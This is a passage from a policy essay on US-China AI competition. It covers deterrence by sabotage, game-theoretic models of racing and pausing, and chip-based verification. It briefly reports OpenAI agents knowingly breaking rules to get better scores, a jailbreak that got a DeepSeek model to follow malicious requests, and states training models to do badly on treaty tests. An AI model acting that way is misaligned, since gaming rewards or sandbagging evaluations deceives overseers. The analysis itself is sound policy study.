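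Threats on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are more believable, because states already routinely spy on and hack each other, but these threats may be too weak to work. If China can slow American AI only slightly with cyberattacks and can do lasting damage only with missiles, Washington may ignore the threat of cyberattacks and doubt that Beijing would dare to launch missiles. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to nothing, so American officials might mistake a serious warning for a bluff.

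He still gives the United States a 60% chance of backing down if China both fears disempowerment and acts on that fear. American voters have little interest in ruling the world and a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war. A president could also present a slowdown as a safety measure instead of a surrender. That would be easier to defend because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI in September 2026. But an attack on American soil could make compromise look weak, and the public might strongly want retaliation even if it had never cared about AI dominance.

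In their RAND critique, Mazarr and his co-authors also argued that a state may be able to block an attack if it reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes, so the threat of attack gives it a reason to hurry and to hide its progress. They warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's AI seemed to endanger their survival. In their view, the technology and the rivalry create the urge to attack, and MAIM is meant to make the situation more stable through measures agreed or announced in advance. This is a good answer to critics who say MAIM would create the danger of preventive attack, but it leaves open how a government could recognize an imminent threat or stop one without starting a war.

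### Expose the data centers or protect them

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. The superpowers avoided nuclear war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each state being ready to strike first. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, keep themselves well informed, avoid falling far behind, and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War for ways to make the AI industry more resilient.

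MAIM and resilience require opposite policies for data centers. Delaney notes that a government that favors MAIM should put its data centers in remote places and leave them somewhat open to foreign spies and hackers, while one that favors resilience should disperse, hide and defend them.

Mazarr's proposal suits gradual, uneven progress, which he expects, and the evidence on expert-level AI workforces mostly supports him. If he is wrong and one state suddenly pulls far ahead, well-protected data centers would let it keep advancing and would deprive its rival of the safest way to resist. Protection also takes years to build, so a rival that expected sabotage to become impossible by 2030 would have a reason to try it in 2029, unless by then it believed it could tolerate the leader's AI.

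## When states race and when they hold back

A state needs to threaten sabotage only if its rival would otherwise race. Whether the rival would race depends on what it could win, what it would suffer if the other state won, and how dangerous the AI would be to both states.

A simple game with two states, using numbers invented for illustration, combines these considerations. Each state either races to build the most powerful AI it can or holds back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone, it gains *W* and the other loses *W*. Racing also risks accidents, above all people losing control of the AI, which would hurt both states regardless of who caused them. Each state's expected loss from accidents is *D1* if one state races and *D2* if both do, so a 4% chance of losing 100 counts as a loss of 4. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain and loss of *W* cancel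 out and each state loses *D2* on average.

| *W* | *D1* | *D2* | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 | −14 | −6 | Both race |
| 10 | 12 | 18 | −2 | −22 | −18 | Both hold back, or both race |
| 10 | 12 | 30 | −2 | −22 | −30 | Both hold back |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 6 | −14 | −20 | One races and the other holds back |

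An equilibrium is a set of choices from which neither state gains by changing its own choice alone.

### Four kinds of race

With accident losses of 4 and 6, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, it gets 6 instead of 0 by racing, and if its rival races, it loses 6 instead of 14 by racing too. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and lose 6 each, although both would have had 0 if they had held back. Promising to hold back wouldn't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it expected the other to keep its own.

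If the accident costs are 12 and 18, neither state wants to start a race, because the danger outweighs the prize. But a state that expects its rival to race will join in, since it would lose 18 by racing and 22 by holding back. This is a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is better for both states, but the fear that a rival will race can be enough to start one. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

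When two racers create a danger of 30, a state holds back even if its rival races. Joining would gain it 10 by keeping the rival from racing alone, but would add 18 to the expected harm from accidents. Neither state's restraint depends on trusting the other. A second racer might add that much danger if either project could escape control, or if competition made both careless.

The race is a game of chicken when it is fairly safe for one state to race but not for both, for example when the cost is 4 with one racer and 20 with two. Each state wants to race if the other doesn't and to stay out if the other does. Each therefore tries to convince its rival that it will never stop, hoping the rival will give up. If both commit to never stopping, each loses 20.

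These results follow from two comparisons. A state will start a race if *W* is greater than *D1*, and join one if *W* is greater than *D2* − *D1*. The threat of sabotage under MAIM is meant to affect the first comparison by making racing alone less rewarding. The second depends on how much danger another racer adds, so a government that believes a race will probably end in disaster may still join if it thinks its rival would cause the disaster anyway.

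The two governments may also disagree about the danger, and one worried government is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose Washington believes the harms are 4 and 6, and Beijing believes they are 12 and 18. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will race too because it expects this.

### How much safety a racer gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that most later ones build on. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. That team's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended; otherwise, there is a disaster. A team scores 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's success, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other.

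A team that cuts safety a little is more likely to win, but its win is more likely to cause a disaster. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the model's equilibrium gives a 50% chance of disaster when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. When every team knows every team's skill, the chance rises to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety until the rival no longer gains by cutting further. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%. With two teams and half the enmity, they are zero and about 42%.

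Sarah Kreps argued in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that rivals would be safer if they could observe each other's progress. The finding that such knowledge adds to the danger complicates her argument. Observation might make war less likely, but a leader would also learn when its rival was close behind. In the model, a leader that knows it is far ahead can choose complete safety, but on average knowledge adds more danger in close races than it removes when the lead is large.

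In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can't decline to build an AI, and a disaster never harms a team more than a win would benefit it. The model can therefore be used to study how reckless a race might become, but not whether states would start one if they thought losing control could harm them far more than winning would benefit them.

### Restraint as self-interest

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions common among people who favor racing: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea. A state that raced to build superintelligence would give its rival good reason to attack before it finished the project, unless the rival didn't understand the danger, couldn't detect the project or thought it could win the race itself. If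 the rival could win, the first state could not be sure of winning.

Even a state that avoided war would face two more dangers. An AI that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give a state such an advantage, and that is when control would be hardest. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to seize power, even in a democracy.

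Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The illustrative game is also a trust dilemma, but its threshold is two-thirds, which is six times as high. So even if we show that restraint can be an equilibrium, we still know little about how much trust it needs.

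They also describe a case in which racing would be rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

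The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates how likely losing control must be before a state would rather hold back than race alone. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the chance must be above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. These thresholds don't depend on how much the state would suffer from a rival's victory, which matters only when the state expects its rival to race.

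Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, according to the post. By those estimates, racing alone would be a bad bet for anyone who thinks losing control would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. A reader replied that winning might be as good as losing control would be bad, and that some leaders may hope AI will save them from dying of old age. Evidence cannot settle how leaders should weigh these outcomes.

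Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the risks, which leaves the dilemma in place. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. This conclusion is fragile because racing alone still ties with mutual restraint and joining a race still beats staying out, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Their case would be stronger if they treated human extinction as much worse than a rival's dominance, a possibility they set aside.

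*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, presents a model in which the game two states are in depends on the payoffs and the odds of winning. The model assumes that one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Coming first is worth *A*, coming second is worth *B*, and a careful country has a chance *x* of beating one that speeds up. If either speeds up, both lose *c*. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, speeding up gains a country 0.2 × 80 = 16 before subtracting *c*. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once *c* is above 16.

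In this model, the danger to both countries is the same whether one speeds up or both do. A country therefore adds no danger by joining a race, so it will always join. The assumption of equal danger is reasonable if all the danger comes from whichever project finishes first. It is less reasonable if two hurried projects are twice as likely as one to lose control of something, or if competition makes each more reckless.

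### A model of a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (May 2026) asked when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

In their model, a state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe but slows it down, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The result depends on four variables:

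- the capability gap Δ between the leader and the follower
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes all
- the cost *C* of an uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1
- the technological uncertainty σ, which makes it harder for the leader to be sure of winning

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so two equal states each have a 50% chance. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equal states under several assumptions.

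| Assumptions | Mutual pause is an equilibrium if *C* is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1, racing carries a 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first, but *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first, but racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Under the first set of assumptions, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they think it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because cutting corners is less likely to decide who wins.

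In the last row, safer racing makes a state more willing to break a mutual pause but less worried about a rival that races. This is because Roussel and colleagues assume that a state gains speed in proportion to the safety it gives up, so a racer that takes fewer risks gets less of a head start. Real safety work might not slow a project that much, and some of it might even help.

When the capability gap is large, the leader can pause while the follower races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with the other assumptions as in the first row. The leader then pauses and the follower races if *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Opponents of an American pause fear something like this. The paper quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But in the model the leader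 pauses because it considers racing worse, and it still finishes first about 62% of the time.

The moratorium in the model is mild, because a state can still win while paused. If both states pause, they keep competing without any risk of catastrophe, and one of them eventually gets a safe superintelligence. The model therefore shows that a state might accept a slower and safer contest, which is considerably easier to agree to than giving up superintelligence for good. It doesn't show that a state would do the latter.

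Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and so are more likely to accept a pause. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, the government safety institutes that followed, and opinion polls. The polls are mostly American, and the US government has not yet adopted a prohibition that 64% of Americans support. The model also requires both governments to be worried, and evidence from one country can show this for at most one of them.

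### Which results hold up

In all these models, states are more likely to hold back if victory matters less. For Armstrong and colleagues, this means less enmity between the teams, and for Abraham and colleagues, a smaller difference between coming first and second. A government might therefore do as much to prevent a race by convincing its rival that losing would be tolerable as by convincing it that superintelligence is dangerous. The commitment problem makes this hard, because the winner might not keep its word.

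In every model that lets the harm from losing control vary, greater harm also makes restraint easier. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. A 2% annual risk of catastrophe may look acceptable to a government that thinks a year ahead, but over 20 years it compounds to about 33%.

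The models differ on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. In the RAND report, it always should. In the moratorium model, it should hold back if losing control would do enough harm, and in the illustrative game, it should hold back if a second racer adds enough danger. Nobody has measured this added danger, although it may be the number that matters most to a government that already believes its rival is racing.

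It is also unclear whether more information would help. Roussel and colleagues expect that states would be more willing to pause if they didn't know who was ahead, but their model doesn't include this yet. Armstrong's result depends on teams adjusting their level of safety precisely to the gap between them, which a government with poor intelligence and a slow bureaucracy couldn't do.

### Gains short of dominance

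In most of these models, a state gains nothing until someone finishes the race, but real AI earns money and improves weapons long before then. Abraham and colleagues account for this in a second version of their model, in which AGI may arrive in any round and, until it does, each country earns a return on the AI it already has.

In the earlier example, speeding up gains a country 16. If the shared cost rises to 20, speeding up to reach AGI first is no longer worth the danger. But if each round lasts a year and has a 10% chance of bringing AGI, restraint still breaks down when a country that speeds up alone earns more than 0.44 extra per year before AGI arrives. That is very little compared with the 80 gained by coming first instead of second. If the annual chance were 50%, the extra return would have to exceed 4. Ordinary profits are therefore most likely to undermine restraint while AGI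 still looks distant. If careful development earned more than hurried development before AGI, those profits would support restraint instead.

Choosing repeatedly whether to race can also help countries hold back. Each country could hold back for as long as the other did, and race forever if the other raced. This threat works if countries are better off in the meantime when both hold back than when both race, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. It fails shortly before AGI, because there may be no later round in which to punish a country that cheats.

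An expert-level AI workforce makes restraint harder still. Katzke and Futerman's argument assumes that what makes superintelligence worth having also makes it dangerous to its owner. Ten million competent AI engineers would be useful to a state and much less likely than a superintelligence to overthrow it. In the illustrative game, *W* might be 3, *D1* 1 and *D2* 1.5. Both states would then race and each would lose 1.5. That is far less than they would lose in a race for superintelligence, but neither would have a reason to stop. If each also gained 3 from its own AI through faster growth and better medicine, both would end up better off than if they had held back.

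In 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, and that the United States could pursue one without racing to superintelligence. The two goals may be hard to separate, because AI workers can also do AI research. A government could spend several years building an AI workforce for ordinary economic and military reasons and find that it was close to superintelligence without having decided to race for it.

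Domestic politics adds incentives that a game between two unified states leaves out. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party also has to win elections every two or four years, so it may value a quick success more than the country's long-term safety. Companies have a similar problem, because the winner keeps much of the profit but would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a global disaster.

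Rendall and colleagues report that the technology industry does much of the lobbying for the idea of a race with China. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. But the industry is divided. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and a month later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for pacing the most advanced AI.

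American voters seem fairly open to restraint. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought too slowly. The Trump administration has nevertheless given the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. Voters may dislike fast progress, but not enough to change their vote.

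### The best case for racing

The usual case for racing to build AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so delay would mean more deaths. They also argue that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, so slowing AI down would slow safety research as well.

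Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a large enough lead can use part of it for safety. If the United States is seven months ahead of China, it can stop for six months at a dangerous point and still finish first, but it can't do so with a lead of only one month. Armstrong's model gives this some support, since a leader far enough ahead in the model has no reason to neglect safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves less time for safety work at every stage. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next. Whether a lead makes up for this depends on how the state got it. A state that leads because it has more chips may have given up little safety, but one that leads because it skipped tests has already lost some of the safety its lead was supposed to provide.

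Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work politically. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or be too weak to resist. Washington would also have to want the regime, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has pursued "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

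The best remaining reason to race is that a rival may race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race, and reply that no state ever is certain. That is a reasonable answer to someone who takes a race for granted, but it would not help a president whose intelligence agencies put the chance of a rival racing at 80%. In the trust dilemma with costs of 12 and 18, a president who believed that estimate should race.

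### Three risks

Rendall and colleagues argue that it would be dangerous for the United States to race China on AI, for three reasons. At most one side can win, and it might be China. The race might also cause a war by making the balance of power uncertain or by convincing one side it was about to lose. Finally, people might lose control of the AI, which Rendall and colleagues consider potentially the worst danger because everyone would lose.

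In the two-state game, *W* already includes the danger of being overtaken, and the harm from accidents, *D1* and *D2*, includes loss of control. We can add the risk of war to *D1* and *D2* because war would also hurt both sides. If racing alone brought an expected harm of 7 from war on top of 4 from accidents, a state that did so would lose 1 instead of gaining 6. The danger of war can therefore discourage a state from starting a race even if its leaders are confident that engineers can control the AI.

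The evidence about loss of control is weak in both directions. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. OpenAI's agents have knowingly broken rules to get a better score, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but they were far from able to take over a country.

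If a state lost control of its AI, everyone would be hurt, so no state wants its rival to lose control. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States work on AI safety even without an agreement and share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

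Sharing safety research can leave both states worse off. Suppose the research cuts accident losses from 12 and 18 to 4 and 6. If the two states were already racing, each now loses 6 instead of 18. But if they were holding back because racing was too dangerous, the research turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, and each loses 6 instead of nothing. The argument for sharing is therefore strongest if a race is already likely. It would also be strong if the research made AI almost completely safe, because even a race would then do little harm.

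### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They rely mainly on other researchers' work, especially that of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. They also see much less secrecy and control over technology than there was in the nuclear arms race.

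Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar case in July 2025, noting that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between companies and countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. At least one of these signs has since weakened, if Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories now keep their best models private.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute treats this as a sign that China would continue if the United States stopped. But Alibaba sells cloud computing and has commercial reasons to promise a great deal, and one company's plan is not a state program. Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI. This suggests that the idea has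 reached the top of the Chinese government, but it doesn't show what he would give up to avoid that risk.

Official Chinese policy seems to focus more on applications. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which set targets for spreading AI through industry, science and public services. China's lead in robots is consistent with this focus, as is Mazarr's account of official thinking there.

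It is hard to know how much of China's focus on AI applications is by choice. China has about a seventh of America's AI computing power, so it might be concentrating on applications because it lacks the chips to do more, and it might behave differently if it had enough. Its public statements wouldn't settle the question, because a state that was secretly racing would have good reason to talk about robots and factories.

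The goals of applying AI widely and building general AI overlap. A government that wants AI in every factory, hospital and ministry will eventually need something close to an AI workforce. China could therefore acquire one without racing to superintelligence, and American planners would have trouble distinguishing this from a race.

American behavior is mixed as well. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump talks about winning the race. Yet his administration has loosened export controls on chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, and a government determined to win would be unlikely to do that.

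If Beijing really is undecided, Washington's actions could determine whether China races. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. In the trust dilemma, China would never race alone, but it races once it expects the United States to, and each country then loses 18 instead of nothing.

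## Terms on which two such states could coexist

If a government can start racing because it fears its rival will, a settlement has to give each government good reason to expect restraint from the other. Proposals for the United States and China take three forms. One coalition could keep its lead and negotiate from that position, both countries could keep rough parity under agreed limits, or both could stop advancing AI before it reaches a certain level of capability.

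### Negotiating from a lead

Amodei's proposal comes closest to current American policy. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic imagines that the United States and its allies have an AI lead of 12 to 24 months. In this scenario, other countries want to join the side with the best AI, which enlarges the market for American systems and the coalition that sets the rules. Washington can then offer Beijing reasons to cooperate on AI governance, trade and military rivalry. Anthropic also expects such a lead to deter aggression, and thinks safety talks with Chinese experts go best when the United States is far ahead.

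China would give up most of its access to American chips and, for some years, its hope of catching up. The United States would give up the income from selling those chips. Amodei told Patel that it would not be right for the leading side to take complete control. If the United States followed that advice, it would also give up some of what it could gain from its lead.

Beijing might accept mainly because it had no better choice, but the leading state could also offer something in return. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "sovereignty guarantee", under which the leading state would keep improving its AI but promise not to threaten other states with it, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Washington and Moscow made a similar promise in 1972, when they limited missile defenses. That promise was fairly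 easy to check because both sides knew what a missile defense looked like. Checking a promise about weapons nobody has thought of yet would require watching a country's entire research system.

Aarne and Petrie also point out that by the time AI produced an unforeseen weapon, the follower would be too far behind to bargain for better terms. It would therefore do better to demand parity early, while it still had some leverage. This is the commitment problem again, and it gives China a reason to reject the offer the United States would most like to make.

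Events in 2026 give Anthropic's view some support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve AI talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But China has leverage too. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after Washington tightened its chip controls in November. Beijing had also suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which American industry needs, and the suspension was due to expire that month.

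Anthropic also argues for a large lead on the grounds that companies in a close race skip safety work. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese companies take misuse less seriously, but they provide little evidence about loss of control. A company short of chips and far behind may also have more reason to skip tests than one that has nearly caught up.

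The arrangement could collapse if the lead disappeared before anyone had negotiated much, which is quite possible because Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months. It could also collapse if the lead grew too large, because a preventive attack or a blockade of Taiwan would then look most attractive to Beijing.

### Whether AI would entrench authoritarian rule

Amodei wants democracies to hold the lead because he fears AI will make dictatorships very hard to remove. Dictators have always relied on people who can refuse orders to watch, arrest or shoot others. The Soviet officials who tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because their troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI systems that read messages, recognize faces and direct drones might never refuse. Anthropic argues that AI could remove this limit on repression, and cites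 Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

China probably already has enough chips to watch its people about as closely as the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, watched East Germans. The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people, or one for every 180. China's chips at the end of 2025 could in principle run 1.4 million to 14 million AI workers on long tasks, or one for every 100 to 1,000 people. But no model could yet do a secret policeman's whole job, and AI can't arrest anyone without officers or robots.

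This complicates the case for an American lead. Patel similarly doubted that staying in power takes much intelligence, and imagined a North Korea whose AI was far worse than everyone else's but still good enough to keep its rulers in place. If he is right, an American lead of one or two years would help protect other countries from authoritarian governments but would do little for the people living under those governments.

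Patel would instead keep trading, because he credits engagement with raising living standards in China. He cites North Korea as a country that stayed authoritarian without it. He suggested that Chinese and American data centers could do different work and exchange the results, so that both economies gained. Amodei, who would sell cures but not data centers, asked whether everyone in an authoritarian country could have a personal AI model that protected them from surveillance and that the government couldn't suppress without losing power. He admitted that people once had similar hopes for the internet. Those models would also have to run on computers that the government couldn't switch off.

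Amodei's deeper hope is that dictatorship will become obsolete, as feudalism did after industrialization. Patel replied that democracy might become obsolete instead, and Amodei agreed that either outcome was possible.

The history of trade supports Patel on living standards. Trade hasn't brought political freedom to China, but he doesn't claim that it has. AI also differs from most earlier exports because it could do the policing itself, so Amodei's distinction between cures and chips is reasonable. But withholding chips can only limit a government's surveillance, and is unlikely to stop it from entrenching itself if the country already has millions of chips.

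### What Chinese officials and scholars say

China's government rejects the idea that one group of countries should set the rules. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that China is willing to keep talking to the United States. According to UA.News' *Китай закликав не ділити країни на блоки у розвитку ШІ*, which relays a Turkish report, his colleague Mao Ning called AI a common asset of humanity and urged countries not to form exclusive groups or put up ideological barriers. Her position would be hard to reconcile with a coalition of democracies that sets global norms.

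Xi Jinping told Trump in November that their countries should guard against AI's dangers and always keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The scholars it interviewed emphasized other subjects. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization called trade the anchor of the relationship and wanted Washington to address the harm from its new chip restrictions.

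"Strategic stability" therefore has a broader meaning in these statements than it does for American nuclear strategists, who use it for a condition in which neither side gains by attacking or escalating. Chinese negotiators might want concessions on chips or Taiwan in return for limits on AI, which would complicate an agreement but also give the two sides more to trade. However, Global Times publishes what Beijing is willing to let foreigners read, and neither scholar proposed a specific limit on AI.

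### Rough parity under agreed limits

The simplest way to keep two AI workforces roughly equal would be to cap each country's computing power in data centers. Aarne and Petrie think governments could check this just by tracking the chip supply. But the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. A cap at China's present level would require the United States to switch off about six-sevenths of its chips. If the cap were set at the American level, China would need about two years to reach it, even if its computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent world rate. A freeze at present levels would be easiest for the United States to accept, but it would preserve the inequality that worries China.

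China might not want to use American chips to close the gap, since a government that fears its rival has good reason not to depend on that rival's factories. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few Nvidia H200 chips because they were trying to build their own alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

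Caps on hardware also become less effective over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed number of chips can do after two years what once took nine times as many. A country with more chips could also use more AI workers to look for better algorithms. Governments could instead cap AI capability as measured by tests, but the tests would have to work even when a state was trying to cheat, which Aarne and Petrie consider technically very difficult.

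Some proposals would have the two states share AI instead of limiting it. The United States could let China run the best American models on protected chips, perhaps at a market price. China could use the models in private but couldn't copy their weights or remove their safeguards, and the United States couldn't later cut off access. This would greatly reduce China's fear of falling behind, but few American presidents would want to defend it to Congress.

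Another option is a mutual veto. Each side's chips would need a regular license from the other, and either side could disable much of its rival's AI by refusing to renew the license. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to use the veto rarely, and compare it to a less explosive version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But the veto would create a new kind of first strike, because a state that had secretly removed the license requirement from its own chips could switch off its rival's while its own kept running.

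Parity would appeal to the United States because it would give China less reason to attack and both countries less reason to hurry, and to China because it would offer security against American dominance. Whether these benefits would keep both states in the deal depends on what either could gain by breaking it. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to keep both sides in the agreement if winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance and the state that breaks the deal first has at most a 75% chance of winning.

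A simplified calculation shows how much deterrence depends on detection. Suppose a state values the present balance at 1, victory at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If cheating wins 75% of the time when there is no catastrophe, its expected value is about 1.13 before counting the risk of catastrophe, so a risk above 11% makes it worse than keeping the present balance. If the rival notices late and cheating wins 90% of the time, the risk has to be above 26%. If the rival notices at once and cheating wins only 55% of the time, its expected value is 0.83, which is worse than the present balance even with no risk of catastrophe.

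The agreement would be much weaker if one government valued victory highly. If it valued victory three times as much as coexistence and had a 75% chance of winning, only a risk of catastrophe above 56% would deter it from cheating. Good inspections could partly offset this weakness, but probably not if the government's leader believed that the winner would dominate the world.

### Stopping short of a capability threshold

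The two countries could also agree to keep their AI workforces but not build superintelligence. Each would give up its chance of a decisive strategic advantage, along with whatever a superintelligence might have discovered. The leading country would give up more, because it would probably have built superintelligence first. But neither would have to give up anything it already had, and they wouldn't need to agree on how many chips each could own.

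The two governments might accept such a deal because losing control of a superintelligence would hurt them both. Some prominent Americans have begun to say that such a loss is likely. Alexandr Wang, who co-proposed MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November essay that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a ban on superintelligence. The article also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation", so the United States is unlikely to sign while he is president.

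A treaty threshold just short of superintelligence would be hard to define. No test shows that a model is that close, and a state could train its model to do badly on whatever test the treaty specified. Negotiators could limit the size of training runs instead, because a very large run needs a great many chips for months. They would have to lower the limit regularly as algorithms improved.

The agreement could also break down quickly. Both states might be just below the threshold, with millions of AI workers able to do AI research, so a state that left might need only a few months to cross it. Combining the threshold with a cap on chips would be safer, because the cap would slow down a state that left. The states would again have to argue over how many chips each should have, but the caps wouldn't need to be equal, since their purpose would be to provide time to react.

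### What inspectors could count

Parity and a capability threshold both require verification, meaning that each side can check that the other is keeping the agreement. Aarne and Petrie propose tracking chips from the factory to the data center. Inspectors would register chipmaking machines, factories, chips and data centers, and would make random visits to each. The table lists what they could check at each stage. The warning times are rough judgments, because nobody has tried this.

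| What inspectors count | How they check it | What a state could hide | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and their machines | Visits to registered production lines | A small unregistered line | Years, while the factory is under construction |
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, random inspections | Smuggled chips, or stocks from before the first count | Months or years, depending on the number |
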